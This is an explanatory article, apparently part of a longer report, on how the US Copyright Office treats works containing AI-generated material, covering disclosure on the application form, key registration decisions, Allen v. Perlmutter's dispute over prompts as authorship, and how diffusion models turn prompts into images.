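Whether the Supreme Court ruled against Thaler or declined to hear his case hardly matters today to someone who wants to register a picture that a machine made by itself. The Copyright Office will refuse the application. If the applicant sues in Washington, the judge must follow the D.C. Circuit. The applicant could sue elsewhere, but would face years of expense and precedents that consistently reject machine authorship. Baker Donelson, in *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2026), told businesses that the outcome "reinforces the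 Copyright Office's position." The denial sets no precedent supporting that position, but it ended the only pending case that could soon have overturned the Office's rule on machine authorship.

Thaler's side expected a denial to have large effects. Thaler warned in his petition, which Baker Botts quotes, that if the Court turned the case away and overturned the Office's test later, "it will be too late," because the Office would already have done irreversible harm to the use of AI in creative work. He was arguing his case, and "irreversible" is hard to credit, but people do decide what to make and how to sell it under current rules, whatever the Court might do in ten years. A marketing manager who read Webber's headline could sensibly assume, for business purposes, that a purely AI-generated image has no copyright in the United States.

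This defense excuses the mistake about what the Court did much better than the mistake about which works the case concerned. Someone who used AI for part of a comic book or film might read the news, decide there was no point in applying, and give up a registration that the Copyright Office would have granted, as it has for hundreds of other works made partly with AI.

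## What does the US Copyright Office register when a work contains AI-generated material?

The Copyright Office registers the parts of a work that a person created and requires the applicant to exclude any substantial parts that an AI system generated. A writer who makes a comic book with AI-generated pictures can therefore register the story, and usually the way the pages combine words and pictures, but not the pictures themselves. The Office had followed this policy for three years when the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case.

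### The rules since March 2, 2026

The denial gave the Office no reason to change its rules. Ten weeks later, on May 12, the Register of Copyrights described the same rules to a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (2026). According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), she also said at the hearing that human selection, coordination and arrangement can qualify as authorship.

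Two U.S. Copyright Office documents set out the rules. *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), in effect since March 16, 2023, tells applicants what to disclose and where on the form to put it. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025), usually called the Part 2 report, explains which human contributions the Office accepts as authorship. In that report, the Office promised more registration guidance and an update to the Compendium, whose 2021 edition predates the boom in AI image generators. Perlmutter wrote in a footnote to her testimony that additional guidance on disclaimers would come "later this year," but there was no sign of it by early December. The Authors Guild's *Copyright Office Increases Fees in 2027* (2026) reports that a rule the Office published on November 18 raises application fees from January 5, 2027, but the increase is not specific to works made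 with AI.

The number of registrations has grown quickly since January 2025, when the Part 2 report put it in the "hundreds." On April 21, 2026, Perlmutter said it had passed 6,000 (Schliep, *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works*, 2026). In testimony three weeks later, she said it had passed 7,000, the latest count available. Both figures are rounded, so the Office probably registered fewer than 1,000 such works in those three weeks.

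These registrations are still a small part of the Office's work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Facts at a Glance* lists 415,780 registrations of all kinds in fiscal year 2025. If the Office issued most of the 7,000 after January 2025, they make up a little over 1 percent of its registrations in that period. The share of registered works that contain AI-generated material is probably higher, because the 7,000 includes only claims in which the applicant disclaimed that material.

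### Filling in the application

Before the Office published its guidance in March 2023, some applicants named an AI system as author or co-author. Others did not disclose any AI-generated material but mentioned the software in the title or the acknowledgments. The guidance requires applicants to disclose such material and to explain briefly what the human author contributed.

The duty to disclose has a firmer legal basis than the Office's views on authorship. The Copyright Act lets the Register ask for any information that bears on the existence, ownership or duration of a copyright, which clearly includes whether a person or a machine made the pictures in a book. A judge who thought the Office too strict about who counts as an author could still accept that it was entitled to ask.

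Applicants must exclude AI-generated content that is "more than de minimis" ("de minimis" is a legal term for something too small to matter). The body of the guidance doesn't define this threshold, but a footnote suggests a workable test by defining the "expressive material" that AI systems produce as output that copyright could cover if a person had created it. Under that test, an applicant would have to disclaim a page of AI-written dialogue but not a comma that AI corrected.

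Many uses of AI produce nothing that an applicant must disclaim. A novelist who asks a chatbot for plot ideas, then writes the book without copying the chatbot's text, is still the author of the whole book. In the Part 2 report, the Office agreed with filmmakers, musicians and others that using AI as an assistive tool does not limit copyright protection. Their examples included removing unwanted crowds from a shot and identifying chord progressions. The Office looks more closely when the system makes expressive choices, and it considers how a person used the software, not the type of software.

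Applicants must use the Standard Application, even if they would otherwise qualify for the shorter form for one work by one author.

| Entry on the form | What the applicant should write |
|---|---|
| Author | The people who contributed expression, but not the AI system or the company that supplied it |
| Author Created | What those people contributed, such as text, or the selection, coordination and arrangement of human and AI-generated material |
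| Material Excluded, under "Other" | A short description of the AI-generated content, followed by "generated by artificial intelligence" |
| Note to CO (Copyright Office) | Any further explanation for the examiner; this entry is optional |

Unlike Thaler, Jason Allen, the artist in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, named himself as the author. But he would not disclaim the parts of his picture that the AI system Midjourney had generated, and the Office refused to register it.

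An applicant who does not know what to write on the form can state that the work contains AI-generated material. The Office then contacts the applicant to work out the details, and sometimes says that there is nothing to disclaim. The Office held a public webinar on the form in June 2023, and the transcript is available as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023).

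The descriptions on the form are brief, which makes them easier to write but less useful later. An author who has mixed their own sentences with a chatbot's can disclaim "text generated by artificial intelligence" without identifying which sentences the chatbot wrote. If someone copies a single chapter, the certificate may not show whether the author owns the copyright in any of it, and a court would have to work that out from drafts and other evidence.

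### Human work that shows through

The Part 2 report describes several ways a person can have copyright in AI output. One is to give the AI system their own work, if that work remains perceptible in the output. The Office's example is "Rose Enigma," a picture by the artist Kris Kashtanova. Kashtanova drew a masklike face with flowers by hand, gave the drawing to an AI system, and added a prompt asking for a photorealistic "young cyborg woman" with flowers coming out of her head.

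The Office could still see the drawing in the output, including the outline of the mask, the positions of the nose, mouth and cheekbones, the arrangement of the stems and rosebuds, and the shape and placement of four leaves. Kashtanova disclaimed "any non-human expression," which included the realistic modeling of the lips and roses, the lighting and the shadows. The Office registered the picture in March 2023 but limited the registration to human artwork that was "clearly perceptible" and separable from the rest.

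Ankit Sahni was less successful with "Suryast." He gave an app called RAGHAV his own photograph, Vincent van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and a value that set how strongly to apply the painting's style to the photograph. The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* (2026) recounts that he applied in December 2021 and listed the app as a co-author. The Review Board issued the final refusal in December 2023, holding that RAGHAV, not Sahni, had determined how to combine the two images.

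The two decisions are hard to reconcile because both artists gave an AI system a picture of their own and got back a new rendering of it. The U.S. Copyright Office says they differ because Sahni's photograph was not clearly visible in the output. But by Sahni's account, the app produces an image with the same "content" as the original photograph, so some of his composition may well have survived. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, the Supreme Court counted the arrangement of a scene as part of the photographer's authorship.

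The scope of each artist's claim probably mattered too. Kashtanova claimed only what remained of the drawing, while Sahni claimed artwork that he credited partly to the app. The Office found that his contribution could not be "distinguished or separated" from the app's. The refusal should not affect any copyright in Sahni's photograph itself, so he could still object if someone copied it.

### Selecting and arranging

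Someone who edits a poetry anthology can have copyright in the choice and order of the poems without owning any of them. The Office applies the same principle to AI-generated material. Its best-known decision on this concerns *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book also by Kashtanova.

Kashtanova wrote the story, generated the pictures with Midjourney and laid out the pages. The application, filed in September 2022, did not mention Midjourney, and the Office registered the whole book. After news coverage revealed how Kashtanova had made the pictures, the Office asked for an explanation. In February 2023 it said it would cancel the registration and issue a narrower one covering the text and the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the words and pictures. The new registration expressly excludes the AI-generated artwork, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The Office has since registered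 several other works on the same basis, and it describes the combination of human text and AI-generated images as relatively common.

Elisa Shupe's novel *AI Machinations: Tangled Webs and Typed Words* took the principle further, because ChatGPT had generated the text. Shupe wrote the prompts and edited the results. The Office refused at first, but after an appeal it registered the book in April 2024 for the selection, coordination and arrangement of AI-generated text. The Fashion Law explains that she could sue someone who reproduced the book in its current form, but probably not someone who rearranged the text. (It dates her application to October 2022, before OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The registration's effective date, October 10, 2023, is a more likely date for the application.)

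The case that has encouraged artists most is "A Single Piece of American Cheese," in which the Office applied the principle within a single picture. Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the AI software company Invoke, began with a generated image of a woman's face. He then edited it by inpainting, which meant marking an area of the picture, telling the system what to put there, and choosing among the results. He did this about 35 times, and one of the edits added the slice of cheese in the title. The Office refused registration in 2024, but Keirsey asked it to reconsider and sent a time-lapse video of the process. It registered the picture on January 30, 2025, the day after it released the Part 2 report.

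Keirsey's registration covers his selection, coordination and arrangement of material generated by AI. In effect, the Office treated the picture as a collage. Nobody owns any of the pieces, so another artist could probably copy the cheese, but copying the whole picture would infringe his copyright. (Keirsey has since discussed registering his work in the Copyright Alliance's *Creator Spotlight with Creative Technologist Kent Keirsey* (2026).)

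Keirsey chose 35 times among things the machine had made, and he also decided where each piece would go and how large it would be, as someone making a paper collage does. The choices alone might not have been enough, because the Office does not regard picking a single output as a creative act. The Office drew a similar distinction in its Part 2 report, where it wrote that tools for regenerating part of an image can let a user control where individual elements go, and that whether this is creative enough depends on the case. The decision therefore does not mean that everyone who uses inpainting can register the result, since someone who regenerates one hand to fix the number of fingers, for example, has arranged very little.

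### Changing what the machine made

A person can also add authorship by editing or painting over an AI system's output. Copyright then covers only the changes, and anyone can use the underlying material. The Part 2 report compares this to a derivative work, such as a film based on a novel, in which the later author owns only what they added. The comparison is not exact, because in law a derivative work must be based on an earlier work of authorship, and purely AI-generated material is not one.

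Applicants have the most trouble predicting how much they must change an AI-generated image for their edits to qualify for copyright. Kashtanova had retouched some of the pictures in *Zarya of the Dawn* in Photoshop. In its February 2023 letter, the Office considered the changes to the character's lips and mouth in one picture too minor to be creative. It could not tell what Kashtanova had done to another picture, in which the character has aged, but accepted that substantial edits could have copyright. Artists who plan to rely on their edits may be unable to show what they changed unless they keep the unedited output.

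Shupe's novel suggests that extensive editing does not always lead to a broad registration. Her lawyer told the Office that she had adjusted "almost every line in some way," including changes to wording and sentence structure. If so, many of the sentences seem to have contained some of her own writing, but the registration covers only how she selected and arranged the text.

These decisions are an imperfect guide to what the Office usually does. The Office had first refused some of the works, and others had attracted publicity, while it published no explanation for most of the 7,000 or so registrations. The Office also decides each application on its facts, and a judge can disagree with its decision.

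### What happens when an applicant leaves out the AI

The Office depends largely on what applicants disclose, as Abbott pointed out in Thaler's case. It found out about Midjourney's part in Kashtanova's comic book and Allen's picture because both had been in the news.

Applicants who mistakenly failed to disclose AI-generated material can correct the record. If the application is still pending, they should contact the Office's Public Information Office, which adds a note for the examiner. If the Office has already registered the work, they should apply for a supplementary registration that describes the human contribution and disclaims the rest. Crowell & Moring's *New Copyright Office Guidelines for Works Generated by Artificial Intelligence* explains that the original registration stays on the record beside the new one.

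An owner who does not correct the record risks losing the registration. Under the March 2023 guidance, the Office may take steps to cancel a registration if the application omitted information essential to deciding whether the work qualified. Cancellation does not end the copyright in whatever a person wrote or drew, but the owner may lose the benefits of having registered early. Kashtanova avoided that problem because the replacement registration kept the original effective date. An applicant who had lied probably could not count on the same treatment. Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about a material fact can also be fined up to $2,500.

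The more serious danger may come in court, because a copier who is sued has every reason to ask how the owner made the work. Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, an owner can still sue on a registration that contains inaccurate information unless the applicant knew it was inaccurate and the Register would have refused registration had she known the truth. The judge must ask the Register whether she would have refused.

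The Supreme Court made the first condition harder to meet in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022). Unicolors, a fabric designer, had registered 31 designs in one application. The rules allowed this only for designs published together, and Unicolors had first offered some of them exclusively to certain customers. After a jury found that H&M had infringed one of the designs, H&M argued that the registration was invalid. The justices held, six to three, that an applicant who gives inaccurate information because of a mistake of fact or law has not done so knowingly.

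So an illustrator who did not know that AI-generated material needed a disclaimer could keep the registration. But Justice Stephen Breyer noted in the majority opinion that judges need not believe everyone who pleads ignorance, and that deliberately avoiding the truth may count as knowledge. In 2026, a publisher with its own lawyers would have trouble claiming it had never heard of the 2023 guidance, while an amateur who filled in the form alone would be more believable.

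Section 411(b) matters most for works that are partly human-made. If an AI system made the whole picture, the owner has no copyright to enforce. But a novelist who wrote every word of a book and falsely claimed to have painted its AI-generated cover has a copyright in the text, and could lose a lawsuit against someone who copied that text because of the false claim about the cover. The novelist could argue that the Office, had it known, would have asked for a disclaimer and then registered the text. The copier would reply that the Office would have refused the application as submitted. It is unclear which argument would succeed, and including a disclaimer in the original application costs much less than litigating the question.

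### An illustrated book

Suppose a writer makes a picture book with 24 illustrated pages. She writes the story herself, uses an AI system to generate a picture for each page from text prompts, and decides which picture goes with which passage. She leaves 18 pictures unchanged. On four pages she corrects the colors by hand and removes a stray finger. On the other two she paints over much of the scene, adding a fox and a snowy village.

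| Part of the book | What she would get | What others could do |
|---|---|---|
| The story | Full copyright in the text | Not copy, translate or adapt it without permission, apart from exceptions such as fair use |
| The 18 unaltered pictures | Nothing in the pictures themselves | Reuse any of them |
| The four lightly retouched pictures | Probably nothing | Probably reuse them |
| The two repainted pictures | Copyright in the fox, the village and anything else creative that she painted | Reuse what remains of the AI-generated picture, if they leave out her additions |
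| The combination of words and pictures | Copyright in her selection and arrangement, if it is creative enough | Reuse single pictures, but not reproduce her arrangement |

On the form, she would name only herself as the author. Under "Author Created" she could claim the text, the painted additions to two illustrations, and the selection, coordination and arrangement of her text with AI-generated images. Under "Material Excluded" she would write something like "illustrations generated by artificial intelligence." The note to the Office would be a sensible place to say which two pages she had repainted and what she had added, since an examiner could not otherwise tell that she painted the fox and the AI generated the trees.

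If a competitor printed the whole book, she could sue over the text without proving anything about the pictures. If the competitor took five of the unaltered pictures and wrote a new story around them, she would probably have no case. If she had instead drawn each scene in pencil first and given the drawings to the AI system, she could claim whatever remained visible of her drawing on every page, as with "Rose Enigma."

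## Can a person become the author of an image by writing prompts?

The writer in that example would hold no copyright in her 18 unaltered pictures, because the Copyright Office does not accept that typing prompts makes someone the author of an image. Thaler's case could not settle whether the Office is right, because he named a machine as the sole author and gave the Office no prompts to consider. Jason Allen named himself as the author of his picture and told the Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Edward Lee, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Allen, told the judge in *Allen v. Perlmutter* that no federal court had yet reviewed the Office's test of authorship for people who use prompts.

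### A prize-winner at the Colorado State Fair

Allen made "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" (roughly, "Space Opera Theater") with Midjourney in 2022. On August 29, it won first prize, worth $300, in a digital art category for students and amateurs at the Colorado State Fair. Allen had disclosed that he used Midjourney. The two judges later said they had not realized Midjourney was an AI system but would have given him the prize anyway.

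He applied to register the picture on September 21, 2022, and did not mention AI. The Office knew about Midjourney from news coverage and asked him for his prompts. He refused, comparing this to explaining a magic trick, which seems less impressive once people know how it works. Instead he listed the kinds of things his prompts had covered, such as the subject, tone, colors, composition and style or era.

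The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Allen's method. Each time he entered a prompt, Midjourney produced a grid of four images. He then picked one and used a feature called "variations" to generate four more with a similar style and composition. Once he had an image he liked, he enlarged it, fixed flaws in Photoshop and enlarged it again with the program Gigapixel AI.

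The examiner thought that Allen's edits had added "new creative authorship" and offered to consider registering them if he excluded the rest of the picture, but Allen wanted to register the whole picture. The Office refused his application in December 2022 and again in June 2023, and the Review Board upheld the refusal on September 5, 2023. The Board found that Allen had not authored the Midjourney image, which remained "in substantial form" in the final work.

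Allen sued in federal court in Colorado on September 26, 2024. The following April he hired the lawyer who was representing Thaler, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. On August 25, 2025, Allen asked Judge William Martínez for summary judgment, meaning a decision without a trial. In a September 3 brief, Lee argued that the refusal conflicted with the Copyright Act, Supreme Court precedent, and copyright law's history of accommodating new ways to create. After a government shutdown delayed the case, the government opposed Allen's request on January 16, 2026, and asked for summary judgment in its own favor. Allen filed the last main brief on February 27, according to the Artificial Inventor Project.

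The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. On July 7, Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) still described the case as undecided, and there was no sign of a ruling by early December.

### What the judge has to work with

Martínez must decide for himself what "author" means in the Act. He must accept the Office's factual findings, including those about how Midjourney works, if substantial evidence supports them, and he can consider only the evidence the Office had.

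Allen's secrecy about his prompts may therefore weaken his case considerably. His complaint describes prompts for women in Victorian dresses singing opera on a stage, for space helmets, for an audience and for a window onto the world outside. But the government points out that when he described his prompts to the Office, he never claimed to have specified details such as the number of people, the particular dresses or where the light came from. The Office never saw the prompts themselves, which would have been the best evidence of how much of the picture he had worked out in advance.

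He also needs to be the author of nearly all of the picture, because he applied to register all of it. In his motion he argued that "at least some" of the work reflects his creative decisions. If he is the author of only some of it, the Office can still insist that he disclaim the rest. Even if he wins, the judge would probably send the application back to the Office to reconsider instead of ordering it to register the picture.

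The government told Martínez that the Office would have issued a certificate for Allen's own contributions if he had agreed to the disclaimer. In 2023, the Review Board had written only that Allen could file a new application and explain why his edits were creative enough.

### The Copyright Office's reasoning

The U.S. Copyright Office set out its general position on prompts in its Part 2 report of January 2025, sixteen months after its final decision on Allen's picture. Copyright protects expression, not ideas, and the Office wrote that prompts are in essence "instructions that convey unprotectible ideas." It accepted that a very detailed prompt could contain the expressive elements a user wants, but thought that such a prompt does not "at present" control what the AI system does with them.

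To show the gap between a prompt and a picture, the Office's staff asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat with glasses and a pipe, wearing a robe and reading a Sunday paper, and added instructions about lighting and style. The image included the cat, glasses, newspaper and pipe, but not the "highly detailed wood environment" they had requested. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the Office noted that the prompt had not specified the cat's breed, coloring, size, pose or expression, or the clothes under its robe, and that the image also contained a stray human hand.

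One picture of a cat is weak evidence for a rule about all prompts. The staff didn't specify the cat's breed or pose, but a longer prompt could have included them. The wood missing from the picture is stronger evidence, because the staff had asked for it.

The Office also said that the same prompt can produce a different picture each time, as Law360's *AI Art Needs Human Input For Copyrights, Gov't Report Says* explains. Something other than the prompt must therefore account for the differences. The Office added that some systems rewrite a user's prompt before acting on it, according to Sookman (2025), a lawyer's commentary on the report. Users of those systems may not know which words produced the picture.

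Finally, the Office compared people like Allen, who revise their prompts many times, to someone "re-rolling" dice. Each new attempt gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them, so the final picture reflects "the user's acceptance of the AI system's interpretation." The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* likens claiming copyright in such a picture to claiming it in something one has found.

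The U.S. Copyright Office limited its conclusion to the technology then available. "[G]iven current generally available technology," it wrote, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control." It also promised to keep watching the technology and the law in case it needed to revisit any of its conclusions.

### How a prompt and random noise become a picture

Most image generators of the early 2020s were diffusion models. Midjourney has not published its full design, but the Review Board described it as working this way. Developers train such a model by adding random noise, like the static on an old television, to captioned images. A neural network is then given each noisy image and its caption, and learns to estimate which part of the image is noise.

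To make a new picture, the program starts with nothing but noise. The network estimates what to remove, as if the noise covered a picture matching the user's prompt. The program subtracts a little of that estimate and repeats the process, often a few dozen times, until a clean picture remains. These steps gradually turn random static into something that looks like the network's training images.

Many systems strengthen the prompt's influence with a further calculation. At each step the network makes one estimate with the prompt, P, and another without it, U. The program then uses

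U + w × (P − U)

where w is a number that the developer or the user sets. If w is 1, the result is simply P. A higher value exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes, so the pictures match the words more closely and also look more like one another. It cannot add a detail that the prompt leaves out. Something has to determine whether the cat is tabby or black, and if the words don't, the starting noise and the training do.

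The early steps mostly settle the layout and the later ones the fine detail. So the composition, which a painter or photographer usually thinks about first, depends heavily on the noise unless the prompt addresses it. The models of 2022 were also bad at following instructions about how many things to draw and where to put them.

This suggests a rough test of what a prompt contributes, which is to keep the words the same, change the noise, and see which features remain. The record in Allen's case includes twelve pictures that Midjourney produced from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher." All twelve show green ceramic owl pitchers, but the pitchers' shapes, shades of green and eyes differ. The pictures share the idea of a green owl pitcher, which nobody can copyright.

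The test is not perfect, because a feature may also recur because of the model's training. A model trained mostly on pictures of bearded wizards will draw beards that nobody asked for. The U.S. Copyright Office argued that if one prompt produces such different pictures, the person who wrote it cannot be the one who turned the idea into expression. That seems right about the features that vary, but it hardly applies to the features that recur, which with a two-hundred-word prompt might add up to a particular scene and not just an idea.

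In other examples in the record, Midjourney's images did not match the prompts. A request for a happy white bunny with low ears produced several bunnies with high ears and one with an ear missing. A request for an elderly woman on a Star Trek spaceship produced a woman who was not elderly in a generic science-fiction setting. According to Midjourney's guide, anything users left out would be "randomized," and asking for a party with no cake would probably produce an image with one.

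The dice comparison fits a user who enters the same prompt repeatedly, since each attempt just starts from new noise. It fits less well when someone revises the prompt in response to each result, because different words change the odds. It also leaves out the variations feature. The government told Martínez that at each stage Allen could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again. But by the government's own account, he could also pick an image and have Midjourney generate others like it, so his choices carried over to later pictures. He could not tell the software which parts to keep, which limits how much this helps his case.

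Allen sees his 624 prompts as evidence of how hard he worked toward a picture he already had in his head, while the government sees them as evidence that he kept going until the software happened to produce something acceptable. The number alone can't settle this, but a log of the prompts might have, by showing whether he was refining a particular scene or exploring whatever came up.

### Cameras

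Allen relied heavily on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, the 1884 photography case. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) recounts his argument that Sarony was the author, even though he used a machine and human assistants, because he made the creative decisions. The government agreed that using a machine does not rule out authorship, but in its view, naming a tone and an era in a prompt is nothing like posing a subject and arranging the light.

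Ordinary snapshots are harder for the Office to explain. Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an example from the Compendium in which ten members of a photography club photograph the Washington Monument on the same afternoon. The Office registers all ten pictures, although some are remarkably similar. None of the photographers posed the subject or arranged the lighting, so it is fair to ask why choosing a spot and pressing a button counts for more than spending weeks describing a scene.

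One answer is that a camera turns the photographer's choices into a picture predictably. A photographer who steps to the left knows roughly how the view will change and can check it before taking the picture. Someone who changes "sunset" to "dusk" in a prompt finds out what else has changed only after the image is generated. The difference is real, but it is smaller for a photographer who holds the button down and picks the best of fifty frames.

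The government also answered that photographers do not own everything in their photographs. It cited *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013), about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter piggyback in front of a church. The court held that the photographer's copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes, the things they carried or the church against a blue sky.

*Harney* may help Allen more than the government suggests. The photographer in that case had a narrow copyright. By the same logic, someone who writes prompts might have a narrow copyright in whatever they specified, which is more than the Office allows. The government would have to reply that without Midjourney's contribution, only ideas are left. That is plainly true of "soft lighting, muted color" but much less obvious for a page-long description of one particular scene. No American court has had to decide the question.

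### A low bar for creativity

In *Feist v. Rural Telephone*, a 1991 case about telephone directories, the Supreme Court called the level of creativity that copyright requires "extremely low." Allen argued that his picture must meet that standard because it "literally won a state art competition," and that the Office had in effect treated it as less original than a directory.

The Office found that the creativity in most of the picture was not Allen's, not that the picture lacked creativity. *Feist* requires a work to be original *to the author*, so a low bar for creativity does not help someone who did not make the work. For example, a person who finds a striking painting in an attic cannot register it because it is striking.

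*Feist* also rules out copyright as a reward for effort, so the government called the number of prompts irrelevant. It quoted a 2008 opinion by Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, who wrote that in assessing originality "we look only at the final product, not the process." That quotation is awkward for the Office because it refused Allen's application over his process. On its appearance alone, the picture would have passed as a digital painting. The two positions are consistent only if the Office looks at the product to decide whether a work is creative and at the process to decide who created it. That division is sensible, but it means the Office cannot dismiss an applicant's evidence about process.

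### Accidents, and other people's work

Allen argued, as Abbott had for Thaler, that artists can adopt accidents as their own. Both cited *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts*, which gives the example of a clap of thunder making an artist's hand jump. The case was about mezzotint engravings made from old paintings. The engravers had departed from the paintings on purpose, so the remark about accidents was not necessary to the decision and does not bind later courts.

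The government's better point was that the artist's own hand makes the accident in the example. A painter who flings paint at a canvas cannot predict every splash, but the splashes come from the painter's own arm and choice of paint. In the government's view, *Bell* lets people adopt their own accidents, but not something that another person or a machine expressed. Allen conceded part of this when he wrote that picking a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner. He would have to reply that he did more to create his picture than a beachcomber does to create a shell, which brings the argument back to control.

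### Directors and commissioners

The Copyright Office rejected a comparison between a user of AI and an artist who directs assistants, because it thought AI did not offer a comparable level of control. Prompting looks similar to the work of a film director, who may never touch the camera or appear on screen but can still shape everything the audience sees by telling other people what to do. Creative Bloq's *US copyright report finally provides clarity on AI art* notes that the Office was judging the technology of the time.

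It was a reasonable judgment about Midjourney in 2022. A director can watch a take and ask the actor to do it again the same way, but pause before turning around. Allen had no way to make Midjourney change one detail and keep the rest. Directors also rarely have to base a copyright claim on their instructions, because a studio usually owns the film as a work made for hire.

The government instead compared Allen to a customer, and earlier cases supported the comparison. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), the court held that a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of the software. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), the court held that a builder who gave a designer a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings was not an author of the drawings.

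*Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991) reached the opposite result. Andrien had assembled a set of maps and directed a printing firm in specific detail as it combined them into one. The court held that he could be the author even though the printers made the final copy, because they had only transcribed what he gave them. So a person can be an author just by giving instructions if carrying them out is "rote or mechanical," which Midjourney's work on Allen's prompts clearly was not.

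The government said little about one difference between these cases and Allen's. When a court rules that the programmer or designer is the author rather than the customer, somebody still owns the copyright. The Office's decision that Allen is not the author leaves his image without a copyright owner. Avery Williams, a principal at the law firm McKool Smith, warned that the policy could leave "hundreds of millions of images essentially authorless." That may be a reason for Congress to act, but it does not make Allen an author, since the law has never assumed that everything worth looking at has one.

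### Do newer tools change the answer?

The Part 2 report came out on January 29, 2025. Within about two months, companies had released models that could edit an existing picture in response to ordinary sentences. The U.S. Copyright Office acknowledged this in a footnote to its brief, citing a March 2025 blog post by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. The Office told Martínez that Allen's case "does not concern newer generation AI models." So even a complete government victory would not settle the question for tools that people now use every day.

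| Tool | What the user can determine | What the software still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed (the number that generates the starting noise) | Which noise the picture starts from, so the same prompt and settings give the same or nearly the same picture | Everything the prompt leaves out |
| Editing by instruction | Which feature of an existing picture to change | The exact form of the new feature, and sometimes changes that nobody requested |
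| Region control | Where a new element goes and roughly how large it is | What the element looks like |
| Reference image | A face, object, style or layout to follow | How closely the result follows it, and whatever surrounds it |

Fixing the seed lets a user get the same picture twice from the same prompt, but this only superficially answers the Office's complaint that results vary, because the user still had no idea what the picture would look like the first time. Seeds are more useful for comparison. Someone who keeps the seed and changes one word can see roughly what that word does and learn to predict its effect.

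Editing by instruction is a bigger problem for the Office's reasoning. A user can now ask for a different lamp in a picture and, if all goes well, keep everything else. That is much closer to what a director does. It also blurs the line the Office drew in the Part 2 report between "prompts alone" and regenerating part of an image, as Keirsey did for "A Single Piece of American Cheese." The report's example of regeneration is a lithograph of a meadow, in which the user marks an area and replaces the trail with a stream.

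ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), Lee's blog, welcomed that part of the report but objected that nobody can separate such editing from repeated prompting. The objection has become stronger since. "Move the lamp to the left of the door" is both a prompt and a decision about arrangement. If the Office would credit someone for marking the spot with a mouse, it is hard to see why it should matter that they described it in words.

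A prompt will never specify every fold in a curtain, so even very obedient software will have to fill in some details. Better tools therefore weaken the Office's factual premise without removing it. They also expose a tension between the Office's two arguments. The Part 2 report based its conclusion on the technology of the day, which implies that better technology could change the answer. In Allen's case, the Office also relied on the commission cases and told the judge that even detailed directions do not make someone an author. A human painter who follows a detailed commission perfectly is still the painting's author. If AI systems are like that painter, no improvement in them would make the person writing the prompts an author.

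The courts will eventually have to choose between these. *Andrien* offers a way to choose, based on how much was left to work out after the person gave the instructions. Under that approach, a user who specifies a scene piece by piece and gets what they specified could be the author of at least those pieces. The Office has not yet changed its rules on prompts to reflect the newer tools. Some Chinese courts have already been more generous to people who write prompts.

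### One lighthouse, made three ways

Suppose an artist types "a lighthouse in a storm, oil painting" and keeps the first image the software produces. Under the Copyright Office's rules she has no copyright in it, and an American court would very probably agree. Bishop would disagree, since she told the Supreme Court that even a prompt of a few words can supply the creative spark. But the artist has contributed an idea that thousands of people have had, and if the software ran again with new noise, it would produce a different lighthouse. The prompt is too short to be copyrighted itself. A long and inventive prompt might be protected as a piece of writing, but that would only stop people from copying the words.

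Suppose she spends three weeks and enters 300 prompts. If she mostly adjusts the wording and waits for a picture she likes, she is in Allen's position, and the Office will say she selected the picture rather than made it. A record of her prompts would help her only if it showed more than repeated attempts.

It might, if she used a newer tool and built the scene deliberately. Suppose she has the keeper lean from the gallery with a lantern in his left hand, puts a half-sunk rowboat at the lower right, and keeps correcting each until it matches what she had in mind. The Office might well register her selection and arrangement of those elements. She could then sue someone who copied the whole picture, but probably not someone who took only the rowboat. If a court accepted Allen's view of authorship, she could own the copyright in the rowboat too.

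In the third version, she draws the scene in pencil, with the tower, the rocks and a path winding up from the shore, and asks an AI system to render it as an oil painting. Foley & Lardner's *Clarifying the Copyrightability of AI-Assisted Works* contrasts a sketch like this with the Copyright Office's cat image. As with "Rose Enigma," she can claim the parts of her drawing that remain visible, but not the brushwork or the color of the waves.

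The drawing might take her ten minutes, but it would give her a more secure claim than three weeks of prompts. That must be galling for someone like Allen, but it follows from the rule that copyright does not reward effort. A sketch is not always enough, however. The builder in *M.G.B. Homes* also supplied one, and it did not make him an author of the finished drawings. If the artist draws only a rectangle for the tower and a wavy line for the sea, all that survives of her sketch in the painting is, again, the idea of a lighthouse by the sea.

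## How have artists and businesses responded, and what can they still protect?

Four days after the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case, the art magazine Hyperallergic ran the picture "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" with an article by Nayyar (2026), *Forget About Getting Your AI Art Copyrighted*. The picture's credit reads "DABUS, Public domain, via Wikimedia Commons." DABUS is probably the wrong machine, but the picture is in the public domain in the United States under the D.C. Circuit's decision, so a magazine there can print it and a shop can sell posters of it without asking or paying Thaler.

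### Reactions to the denial

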